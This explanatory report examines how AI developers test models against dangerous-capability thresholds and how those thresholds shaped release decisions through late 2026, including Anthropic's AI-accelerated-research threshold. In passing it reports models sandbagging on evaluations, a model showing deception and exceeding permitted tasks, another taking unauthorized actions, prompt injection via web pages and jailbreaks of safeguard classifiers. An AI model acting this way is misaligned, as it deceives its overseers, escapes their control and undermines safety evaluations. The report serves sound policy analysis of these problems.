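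Attempts to improve elicitation can introduce errors. To prevent refusals from lowering the scores, Anthropic's experts mostly used an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safeguards. Anthropic suspects that this version had somewhat worse scientific judgment than the released model. Poor judgment was a main reason Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the higher biology threshold, so using the earlier version could have biased that conclusion. The company saw similar weaknesses in the released model and kept its conclusion, but with modestly less confidence.

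Saturation is the opposite problem, where a model does so well that the test can't measure further improvement. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities, but could not find one. It still judged that the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment on the model's mistakes, the trend across earlier models, and a small amount of information from Anthropic. The judgment may well be right, but it is a forecast from a trend and would be wrong about a model that broke it.

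Most biology tests use safer tasks as proxies for dangerous ones. Anthropic plans to retire one such test, in which models try to design DNA fragments that get past DNA suppliers' screening. The test's automatic grading can reject some designs that might work and accept others that would not produce a functioning virus, so a score could be too low or too high.

Proxies can also contradict each other. Anthropic's higher threshold covers models that can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts now needed to develop a novel weapon. In one exercise, five biologists, each paired with a specialist in using AI models, planned a defense against an imaginary crop disease. Two were plant pathologists and three were not, yet graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart. Anthropic agrees that the three biologists from other fields largely closed the gap in expertise. Taken alone,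 that looks like evidence that the model has crossed the threshold. But the company gave more weight to experts who had tried to plan attacks with the model and found few new ideas and many errors that only a specialist would catch. That choice is defensible, but it was a judgment that the test scores did not settle.

Finally, a model may recognize that it is being tested and deliberately underperform (sandbagging). Further training on examples of the task can sometimes bring out the hidden ability, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that no such examples exist for abilities that exceed what humans can do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its analysis of misaligned models that models may recognize evaluations more often than the company believes. Sandbagging is worse than random error because it always makes a model look safer than it is, so repeating the test does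 not average it out.

### What companies say about models near a threshold

Developers are fairly open in recent system cards about their doubt over whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic wrote in September that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model is past the basic weapons threshold. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. On a set of virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, against an expert average of 0.221. Anthropic concluded that the model "may" cross the threshold and kept the protections it already applied to earlier models.

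The higher threshold has been harder to assess. In June, Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below it, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it placed Mythos 5.1 below the threshold too, but for both models it restricted access to some biology research abilities more tightly than it had for weaker models. A forum post, *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, concludes that companies now make many of their decisions in the grey area below a threshold, and proposes warning levels to guide those decisions.

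The most recent case is Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes it as the same model as Claude Fable 5.2 but with looser biology and cybersecurity safeguards, and says organizations must apply to use it. Anthropic again judged it below the higher threshold. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), quotes the evidence from the system card. Teams used the model to write research plans, and no plan has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. In each of two exercises, at least 13 of the 16 participants said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed.

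Mowshowitz agrees with the decision and thinks Anthropic usually decides well by gathering data and then going by "vibes". But he objects that Anthropic hasn't made clear what higher number would have triggered the threshold. The estimate of time saved nearly doubled without changing the decision, while the feasibility score stayed low and apparently mattered a lot. Without a score fixed in advance, an outsider can't tell whether 5 out of 10 would have been enough.

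Mowshowitz also doubts that this method will catch a sudden jump before it happens, because each model looks like a modest improvement on the last until someone finds a way around the remaining weaknesses. His doubt seems justified, because the argument that a model is below the threshold rests on a list of things it does badly, and the Naptime result shows how quickly better tools can remove such a weakness. Anthropic acknowledges a similar possibility for misaligned models in its August Risk Report, which lists sudden changes with scale among the limitations.

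Cybersecurity tests allow firmer conclusions, at least when they show that a model is over a threshold. Testers can carry out an attack on their own machines and observe the dangerous ability itself, whereas in biology they have to infer it. OpenAI used working attacks as part of its evidence that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical threshold. Anthropic's wording on cyber instead compares models with one another. It called Mythos 5 the most capable model it had tested on cyber tasks, far ahead of Opus 4.8 but only modestly above Claude Mythos Preview. That comparison shows whether the risk has grown, but not whether it has become too large. Mowshowitz, discussing the August report in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found it odd that the company leaves cyber risks out of its core analysis.

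### Do thresholds need exact measurement?

Some critics think these problems undermine the frameworks themselves. Collman, Rogero and Brewer work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to end in disaster by default. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, they review five companies' policies from 2023 to 2025 and argue that the policies treat measured performance as actual ability. Where Google DeepMind wrote of models "reaching" a critical level, they insert the words "assessed as". More practically, they object that none of the companies estimated how often its tests would miss a dangerous model or said how many misses it would accept. OpenAI's first framework let the company investigate and overrule false alarms, but gave it no way to notice when its tests had missed a danger.

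Companies expect to see warning signs, called precursor abilities, before a dangerous ability appears. Barnett and Thiergart, from the same institute, also argue that the gap between the two may be shorter than the interval between tests, or that both may appear together because the same improvement produced them. Testing today's model more thoroughly would not solve this, because the problem is predicting what the next model will be able to do.

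The reply is that a threshold can work without exact measurement if the company acts early enough. If safeguards are required once the probability of danger passes 5%, staff don't have to know whether it is 10% or 60%. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that also helped fund the novice trial, explains in its report *Frontier Capability Assessments* how companies can do this. They first compare a new model with an older one that they consider safe. If the new model is stronger, they test whether it removes a specific obstacle for an attacker, such as a lack of laboratory skills. If it does, they can add precautionary safeguards at once or go on to simulate much of an attack. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds and Anthropic's handling of the basic weapons threshold follow the same logic.

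This answers much of the criticism. Collman and colleagues credit Anthropic for its emphasis on precursor abilities, and their objection is strongest when a company cites a low score as its reason for omitting safeguards. Barnett and Thiergart also accept that testing can in principle rule out misuse if the testers are better than the attackers at getting results from a model. They think testers can probably outperform amateurs but perhaps not governments. Testing is therefore more likely to show that a model is below the basic weapons threshold, which is about novices, than below the novel-weapons threshold, which is about well-resourced teams. If someone steals the weights, even the testers' advantage over amateurs may shrink, because the thieves can retrain the model as they like.

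A safety margin has to be wide enough, and choosing its width requires some of the knowledge that the tests fail to supply. A company that acted at half the dangerous score would have been far too late for a jump from 5% to 71%. Comparing new models with earlier ones can also mislead, because small gains compound. If each release is 10% more capable than the last and staff call every step modest, the eighth will be more than twice as capable as the original model. The company therefore has to keep comparing new models with the original.

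Precaution also depends on whether a company can provide the safeguards a threshold requires. Anthropic says it could protect against basic weapons on its own at reasonable cost, so it was easy to err on the side of caution when a result there was doubtful. It does not expect this to hold at higher levels, and cites a RAND report that calls security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". If a company can't rule out an ability that requires such security, and can't provide it, being cautious would mean holding the model back. That gives the company a much stronger incentive to conclude that the model is below the threshold.

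## Have thresholds changed what companies released, and how?

No threshold clearly caused Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind to hold back a finished model in any of the main decisions they had made public by early December 2026. Thresholds did affect which safeguards some models came with. But the longest known holds were for other reasons, such as hacking ability that no threshold covered, poor results in alignment tests, and doubts about the company's own security.

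| Decision | Test result | What the framework required | What the company did | Did a threshold make the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic could not rule out that it met the basic weapons threshold | Stronger safeguards against misuse and theft | Released it with those safeguards | Probably, by prompting the work before the tests |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | No definitive evidence that it reached High in biology | Safeguards, if High | Treated it as High and released it with safeguards | Probably for the safeguards; no sign of a delay |
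| Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro | Past the alert threshold in cyber, below the critical level | An assessment and a response plan | Released both and continued its mitigations | Unclear |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | A large jump in hacking ability | Biology safeguards, but no limit on release | Gave it only to selected partners | No |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Reached Critical in cyber | Safeguards during development and before release | Monitored its use, then released it with restrictions | Probably |
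| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Fell short in alignment tests | No capability threshold at issue | Shelved the release | No |
| Anthropic's unreleased models, November 2026 | Classifiers below the company's standard | Amodei cited standards for safeguards | Delayed one training run and paused general releases | Not visibly |

### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Earlier models had ASL-2 protections, which included training to refuse dangerous requests and defenses against opportunistic theft of the weights. ASL-3 was meant to guard against more determined misuse and against theft by sophisticated attackers other than governments.

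Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on some tasks used as proxies for weapons work, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Some outside testers also found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic had not decided whether Opus 4 crossed the threshold. It explained at the time that its policy required the higher protections if a model reached the threshold or if staff had not yet established that the model was sufficiently far below it. Anthropic called applying them precautionary, but under that wording they were mandatory while it remained unsure.

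Opus 4's own test results probably didn't determine its safeguards, though. After launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic decided to protect its next most advanced model even if nobody had yet shown a need. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was well below the threshold, but its improvement on the biology tests changed Anthropic's plans because staff expected its successors to come close to the threshold. They wanted the protections ready early and expected to need practice with them. Anthropic would therefore probably have released Opus 4 with the same safeguards even if it had scored somewhat lower.

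Anthropic tested a second new model, Claude Sonnet 4, at the same time. Its gains were more modest, and it kept the older protections. This difference is weak evidence that scores determined safeguards, because Anthropic had promised in advance to give the newer protections to its most advanced model, and Sonnet 4 was the weaker of the two. Staff following that plan would have produced the same difference whatever the scores.

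The safeguards were substantial. Separate language models, called classifiers, scan users' requests and the model's answers in real time and block a narrow range of information, at first only about biological weapons. They are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are methods that reliably get past a model's defenses over a long series of questions. They are not meant to hide single facts that anyone can look up. Outside testers paid to break the system found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic says it found remedies for them.

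Anthropic put in place more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. One requires two people to authorize access. Another limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. The weights are so large that a thief would need a long time to copy them out at that speed, which gives security staff a chance to notice.

Anthropic reserved the right to remove the protections if further tests cleared Opus 4. It did not use the threshold's ambiguity to do so, and in February 2026 it reported that it had been improving the protections ever since. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* points out that in 2023 the company had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, but its May 2025 policy contained no public definition. A spokesperson replied that an October 2024 revision had superseded that promise. Either way, outsiders could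 check the safeguards for Opus 4 against a published standard, but they had much less basis for checking Anthropic's conclusion that the model did not need ASL-4.

### ChatGPT agent

Two months later OpenAI faced a similar choice over ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and runs code for users. OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, gave the same account to Fortune (2025), and a colleague said a release without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". The safeguards included refusals of suspicious requests and a system that flagged others for expert review.

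Once OpenAI treated the agent as High, it had to show that its safeguards worked, and outside testers could try to disprove that claim. For a model below the threshold, a company can instead argue that the model is too weak to do much harm.

The test results may not be why OpenAI classified the agent as High. On OpenAI's tests of dangerous abilities, the agent did about as well as o3, which OpenAI had released that April without treating it as High. Perhaps the agent's tools made similar scores more worrying, or OpenAI had become more cautious. But OpenAI may also have begun to use the High label once its safeguards were ready. In that case, the progress of the safeguards would have determined when a model counted as dangerous. The scores don't show which explanation is right, partly because a model that browses the web may, as OpenAI notes, score well by looking up answers rather than working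 through the problems.

OpenAI also added safeguards to the agent that were unrelated to any capability threshold. It switched off the agent's memory and restricted its network access because of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page for the agent to find. The company evidently doesn't need a threshold to take precautions, at least against attacks that could soon hurt its own customers. A written threshold may matter more for biological attacks, which are rarer and would mostly harm people who aren't customers.

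The High label soon became routine. OpenAI gave GPT-5's thinking model the same treatment in almost the same words. It extended the label to cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, a release that drew a complaint about its safeguards, and applied it in both areas to GPT-5.5 Instant, a model from its faster line. When a company treats nearly every new model as High, the threshold no longer helps it tell releases apart. The threshold can still keep a minimum set of safeguards in place, which is useful if the models are dangerous without them.

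### Google DeepMind's alerts

Under Google DeepMind's first framework, if a model reached the test thresholds before its safeguards were ready, the company would pause further deployment or development, or "implement additional protocols" such as more precise tests. It added early-warning alert thresholds in February 2025.

According to the Gemini 3.1 Pro model card, as quoted by ConductAtlas, both Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the alert threshold for cybersecurity, but neither offered attackers as much help as the critical level requires. Google released both models and described its response only briefly: "We continue to deploy mitigations in this domain."

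That sentence could be true whether or not the warning system is effective. Google DeepMind (2025) describes adding safeguards before models reach the critical levels as part of its standard development process, so some of the measures would have been in place without an alert. To show that the alert mattered, the company could publish which safeguards it added afterwards, when it added them, and what it would have done if the model had not triggered the alert.

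An outsider also can't easily judge whether the response was large enough. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind calls its estimates of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios "highly uncertain" because there is little historical data. It uses them to rank dangers rather than to predict losses, which is reasonable, but a ranking doesn't show how much protection each danger requires.

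### The first Mythos model

Anthropic's decision not to sell Claude Mythos Preview, the best-known case of a company withholding a model for safety, did not result from the company's thresholds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model states in a footnote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

The policy allowed Anthropic to sell Mythos Preview to anyone. It had no threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic found it hard to be confident about whether the model had crossed the basic weapons threshold, and applied its biology classifiers anyway. It judged that the model was below the higher threshold, for novel weapons, and that the risk there would remain low even after a general release. It also judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for automated research, though with less confidence than for any earlier model.

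One of those judgments depended on how to read the threshold. Anthropic acknowledged that on a "very literal reading", Mythos Preview and many other models already gave expert teams significant help toward novel weapons, because they made such teams generally more productive. It took the threshold to mean much more help than that, like constant access to a world-leading expert. That reading is sensible, because a threshold that any good research tool crosses would be useless. But Anthropic explained it in the same document as the results, so outsiders can't tell whether staff chose this reading before they saw the results.

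Anthropic limited the release because of the model's hacking ability. In testing, the model found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploited them without human help. Anthropic gave it to partners who maintain important software so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had the same help. Staff had begun using an early version internally on February 24, 2026, after a 24-hour review of its alignment, the first such review Anthropic had held.

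Capability evaluations can therefore change a release even without a threshold. A threshold might have added a condition for ending the restriction. Without one, Anthropic had to decide as it went along which safeguards were good enough for a general release, and outsiders had no earlier standard to hold it to.

The general release came on June 9. Anthropic offered a newer model in two forms: Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that blocked risky work in biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos 5, without those safeguards, for a few trusted partners. In October Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, listed the wait among nine decisions that he said had hurt the company commercially. *"I take responsibility"* (Constantin, 2026) reports him saying that Anthropic had its first models of this class in February and "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Amodei was answering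 a critic and had an interest in making the sacrifice sound large, but the dates support his main point, that the company kept a commercially valuable model from most customers for about four months.

The safeguards had problems after the wait. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that within two days of the launch, Anthropic was changing course on its practice of quietly downgrading certain requests, which users had criticized. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* calls the cautious rollout justified but reports that someone apparently got around the safeguards shortly after the release. The White House, not Anthropic, then paused the deployment (Mowshowitz, *AI #173*).

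### Holds that followed bad behavior

In the summer and fall of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both held back work because of how their models had behaved, not because of what the models could do.

Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that it reported in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions. Anthropic was the second leading AI company to disclose such a pause, after OpenAI (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

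OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, shortly before its planned October release. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, showed more deception, and had trouble staying within the tasks it had permission to do. This is the clearest public example of a test result stopping a release. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

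GPT-6.1 Astra is useful evidence that internal tests are not always for show, but it doesn't establish the same for capability thresholds. A deceptive model that exceeds its instructions is a worse product as well as a more dangerous one, so OpenAI's commercial interest and its safety standard partly favored the same decision. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon may be an excellent product for nearly everyone else, so a capability threshold may conflict with a company's commercial interest.

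### What Anthropic delayed in November 2026

News reports disagree about what Anthropic announced on November 30. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports a six-week delay in a model's public release, while ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports a delay in training. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) refers to a pause in release in its headline but a pause in training in the article. Amodei described several separate holds in one essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which may explain the confusion.

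Anthropic delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation. Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it then met, and it wanted the time mainly to improve the protection of the weights and the model's alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision. He may extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

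The other holds concern models that Anthropic had already trained. CyberScoop quotes Amodei as writing that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models", which delayed some launches. Staff had found that the classifiers against misuse were not yet good enough for more capable models, and the pause is to last until the classifiers improve. Anthropic had also delayed full internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, distinguishes the training delay from the paused launches. Lotz also reports an experimental 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a newly trained frontier model in research to improve later ones.

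The training delay can't be a response to the new model's test results, since there was no model to test. Anthropic had announced earlier that month that it met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, but Amodei gave security and alignment as the reasons for the delay. The pause on general releases is closer to an if-then commitment, because Anthropic is holding back more capable models until the better classifiers they need are ready. Outsiders can't see any standard for the classifiers that Anthropic set before it judged them inadequate.

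The effect of the delays is also in dispute. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports a median estimate from his group's model that the pretraining delay sets back dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, because other research continues. He thinks this slightly underestimates the effect. The two claims are compatible, because a delay can set a company back against its competitors while doing little to slow the field.

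A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would now spend its computing power on later stages anyway. Another replied that employees would probably expose such a public pretense. Neither offered evidence. ABC News reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. That isn't good evidence that the delays cost Anthropic nothing, because the company had been public for less than two weeks and, Nolan reports, rumors that it had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the weekend.

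Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees, including several senior leaders, from building models to work such as security and alignment, according to Nolan. This reassignment is harder to explain as a public gesture than a change in the training schedule is, because the company gives up their work on new models while they do other work.

### Has a threshold alone stopped a release?

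GPT-6 Astra is the closest example of a threshold changing a release. Meeting the Critical threshold plausibly led OpenAI to monitor the model and limit access to its strongest cyber abilities. But OpenAI released the model two days after announcing that it met the threshold. Anthropic had also restricted Mythos Preview over similar abilities without a threshold, so OpenAI might have restricted Astra without one too.

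A company may also have stopped a release without telling anyone. In August 2026, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos and did not plan to release it. The public learned of the model from Anthropic's risk report. A company that doesn't publish such reports could abandon a model after a bad test without anyone outside knowing about the model or the test. A plan to keep a model internal also doesn't prove that a threshold was the reason, because a model can be too expensive to sell.

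The absence of known stops is weaker evidence against thresholds than it seems. Companies treated three models in the table (Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-6 Astra) as past a threshold, or possibly past it, and released them with safeguards. Suppose thresholds do make companies visibly delay a release when its safeguards are late, and safeguards are late half the time. The probability of three releases without such a delay would then be only 12.5%. If companies prepare well and safeguards are late only 10% of the time, the probability rises to about 73%. If thresholds never delayed anything, the same record would be certain, so for well-prepared companies the record hardly favors either explanation. These numbers are invented, but they show why a company that plans ahead can look from outside like one that ignores its thresholds.

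### Did thresholds force companies to prepare?

Anthropic says it hoped its policy would be an "internal forcing function", so that staff would treat safeguards as launch requirements and build them faster. In February 2026, the company judged this a success, crediting the ASL-3 standard with pushing it to develop increasingly accurate classifiers. It also said that some other companies had since adopted similar classifiers to guard against biological weapons.

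The timing supports this account. Anthropic committed to ASL-3 protections before it had tested Opus 4, and offered rewards for breaking the new classifiers while they were running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did not need them. The evidence on Opus 4 was ambiguous enough that a company that only wanted to justify a release could have waited for the test results and tried to argue that the model was below the threshold. Anthropic instead accepted extra computing costs and some wrongly blocked requests.

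Critics can accept all of this and still say that the threshold was used to certify a release that was going to happen anyway. No public evidence suggests that a biology threshold changed the launch date of Anthropic's Opus 4 or OpenAI's ChatGPT agent. The evidence about Anthropic's motives also comes mainly from Anthropic, which had reason to report that its policy worked because it wanted competitors to copy the policy and wanted it to inform regulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, observes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite a near-term disadvantage and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances dictate its choice in ways that are not obvious. Outsiders can't tell which of these happened from the fact that a model was released with safeguards.

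The two claims are partly about different decisions, because a threshold can determine what a company builds before a launch without determining whether the launch goes ahead. The evidence that thresholds determined what companies built is fairly good for Anthropic's biology safeguards. It is weaker for OpenAI, because ChatGPT agent's scores were so close to those of o3, and weaker still for Google DeepMind, which has published little about what its alerts changed.

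Anthropic might have built the classifiers without a threshold, as it later did for cybersecurity, but the threshold may have helped it prepare in time. The biology safeguards, which had a written threshold behind them, were ready when Opus 4 was, but the first Mythos-class model, built when Anthropic had no cybersecurity threshold, waited about four months for a general release. The lack of a threshold may not explain the whole wait, because the jump in hacking ability was unusually large. Still, a company that has planned for a dangerous ability should need fewer emergency delays when it appears. If so, a threshold that works well will seldom stop a release, and the best evidence of its effect will be in budgets and work plans that companies do not publish.

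## What happened when Anthropic neared its threshold for AI-accelerated research?

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research. Outsiders can follow this decision more closely than most because Anthropic let an independent evaluator examine its internal data and had to describe its risks to investors as it prepared to sell shares.

The threshold concerns a feedback loop. If AI systems do much of the work of improving AI, each model could help build the next one sooner, and a company would have less and less time to prepare safeguards for new abilities. Anthropic warns in its policy that this could make every other danger it lists develop very quickly.

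### The entry-level researcher

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research to its policy in October 2024. The same revision dropped tests specified in advance and instead required staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough from the threshold, so there was no fixed score a model had to stay under. In March 2025, Anthropic split the threshold in two. A model reached the lower level if it could fully automate entry-level AI research, and the higher level if it could dramatically accelerate progress.

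By late 2025 that case was getting harder to make. *wunan's shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a critic of the system card for Claude Opus 4.5. All of Anthropic's tests of AI research were close to saturation, and heavy users estimated how much the model had multiplied their productivity, with a median answer of two times and a mean of more than three. The critic saw "very little evidence ruling out imminent dramatic" acceleration. Commenters suspected that the estimates were inflated, partly because METR had found that people tend to overestimate how much AI speeds up their own work.

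Anthropic again relied partly on a staff survey in its February 2026 Risk Report, which concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report and thought the survey provided little evidence because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion based on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests supported it, as did the lack of any public report of Opus 4.6 automating a key field. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic relied substantially on evidence the public can't see, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

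METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. If every researcher in a company works three times as fast, progress may accelerate even though no model can replace the most junior of them. That acceleration would not cross a threshold based only on whether a model can do someone's whole job.

### What counts as double

Under the definition in force since July 8, 2026, Anthropic meets the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost. It also meets the threshold if progress in AI shows "dramatic acceleration" that probably comes from automating research.

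Acceleration counts as dramatic only if Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities overall to improve at double the earlier rate. That means twice the rate the company would expect without much help from AI, and also twice the fastest rate it sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

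"Double the rate" means fitting two years of AI progress into one, and the gains compound. In the policy's example, a company triples both its training compute and the efficiency of its algorithms in a year. Together these are worth a 9-fold increase in compute, which Anthropic calls the effective scale-up. Fitting two such years into one makes the scale-up 9 × 9, or 81-fold, rather than 18-fold.

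If compute still only triples, better algorithms have to supply the remaining 27-fold improvement, which is three years of progress at the old rate of 3-fold a year. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) extends a similar calculation to account for the compute researchers need to test their ideas. In a simple model where compute and labor matter equally, tripling the rate of algorithmic progress without extra compute takes nine times as much research labor. Cotra puts the speed-up that researchers would now need at perhaps ten times, because ideas get harder to find. Informal polls of Anthropic's staff produced an average of about 12. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, but it shows why a staff member can feel several times more productive while the company remains well below its threshold.

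In July, Anthropic also narrowed the definition so that the threshold is not met if AI progress is steady or slowing overall, even if progress would be far slower without AI. Anthropic reasons that AI may then only be making up for a slowdown from other causes, and the trend could continue. This fits a threshold meant to catch the start of a runaway loop. In the same revision, Anthropic acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

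### The difference between 1.97 and 2

In its August 2026 Risk Report, which covered its models as of July 15, Anthropic wrote that leading indicators pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The company was fairly confident that other factors had caused the 2025 speed-up, but thought its AI models had become a key factor in sustaining the faster pace.

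"Less than a factor of 2" covers a wide range. In the policy's example, a factor of 1.1 would raise the 9-fold scale-up to about 11-fold, while a factor of 1.97 would raise it to about 76-fold, close to the 81-fold that counts as double.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had access to the private version, calculated from its figures that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

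METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the July models were low. But METR found it plausible that the models had already crossed what it calls Anthropic's "early warning threshold". Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations still leaned toward thinking they had not.

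These judgments are compatible. Suppose, for illustration, that the estimate of 1.97 had a 95% interval from about 1.4 to 2.7. The chance that the true factor exceeded 2 would be about 46%, compared with 50% for an estimate of exactly 2. Few sensible decisions would depend on that difference. But a reader of the public report might have taken "less than a factor of 2" to mean about 1.5 and, with the same relative uncertainty, put the chance at only about 4%. METR's complaint about the wording therefore matters more than the gap between 1.97 and 2.

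### What METR could and couldn't publish

On the same day, METR released a broader study of Anthropic's pace up to October. From August 12 to October 29, according to Brinsa, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with researchers. METR did not ask for or receive access to the unreleased models.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The main public evidence is that an index combining many benchmarks rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The confidence interval for that estimate, 1.5 to 2.8, reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under different assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are, the estimate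 ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

The baseline is uncertain too. Anthropic may have had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which would make the later increase look larger. The policy also compares the current pace with the fastest sustained pace, so doubling the average rate wouldn't necessarily meet the threshold.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other factors had played a large part in late 2025. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates from METR's numbers that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. A factor of 1.7 is compatible with meeting the threshold, because the policy requires only that a substantial part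 of the doubling plausibly come from automation.

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's stated reason was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions and indicate where redactions affected them, but it warned that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal" (quoted in Brinsa).

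Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. This is plausible, since a description of how AI speeds up research could itself speed up research elsewhere. But the same reason would apply to most evidence about whether Anthropic had met this threshold. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) said he would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the assessment at all. He suggested that Congress ask for the full version and endorsed a proposal to subpoena the company.

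### Two answers in two days

Anthropic's public position changed over the next few days. Zinner compared the company's filings for the share sale with the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| October 26 | Original filing | It might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| November 2 | First amendment | It had failed to notice one in time in the past; it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
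| November 9 | Mythos 5.2 system card | This model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| November 10 | Second amendment | Anthropic had met the threshold |

The last two statements are compatible because they cover different things. In the system card, Anthropic assessed a single model, which it did not consider close to replacing its research staff. In the filing, it based its determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and explicitly not on what it had observed from current models. Under the policy, an expected doubling counts as well as an observed one, so a company can meet the threshold before any of its existing models does.

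Counting expectations makes sense because benchmark scores improve only after researchers have done the work that improved the models. A company that waits for a clear trend will therefore learn about an acceleration late, and Anthropic had told investors that this had already happened to it once. The rule serves much the same purpose as Google DeepMind's alert thresholds.

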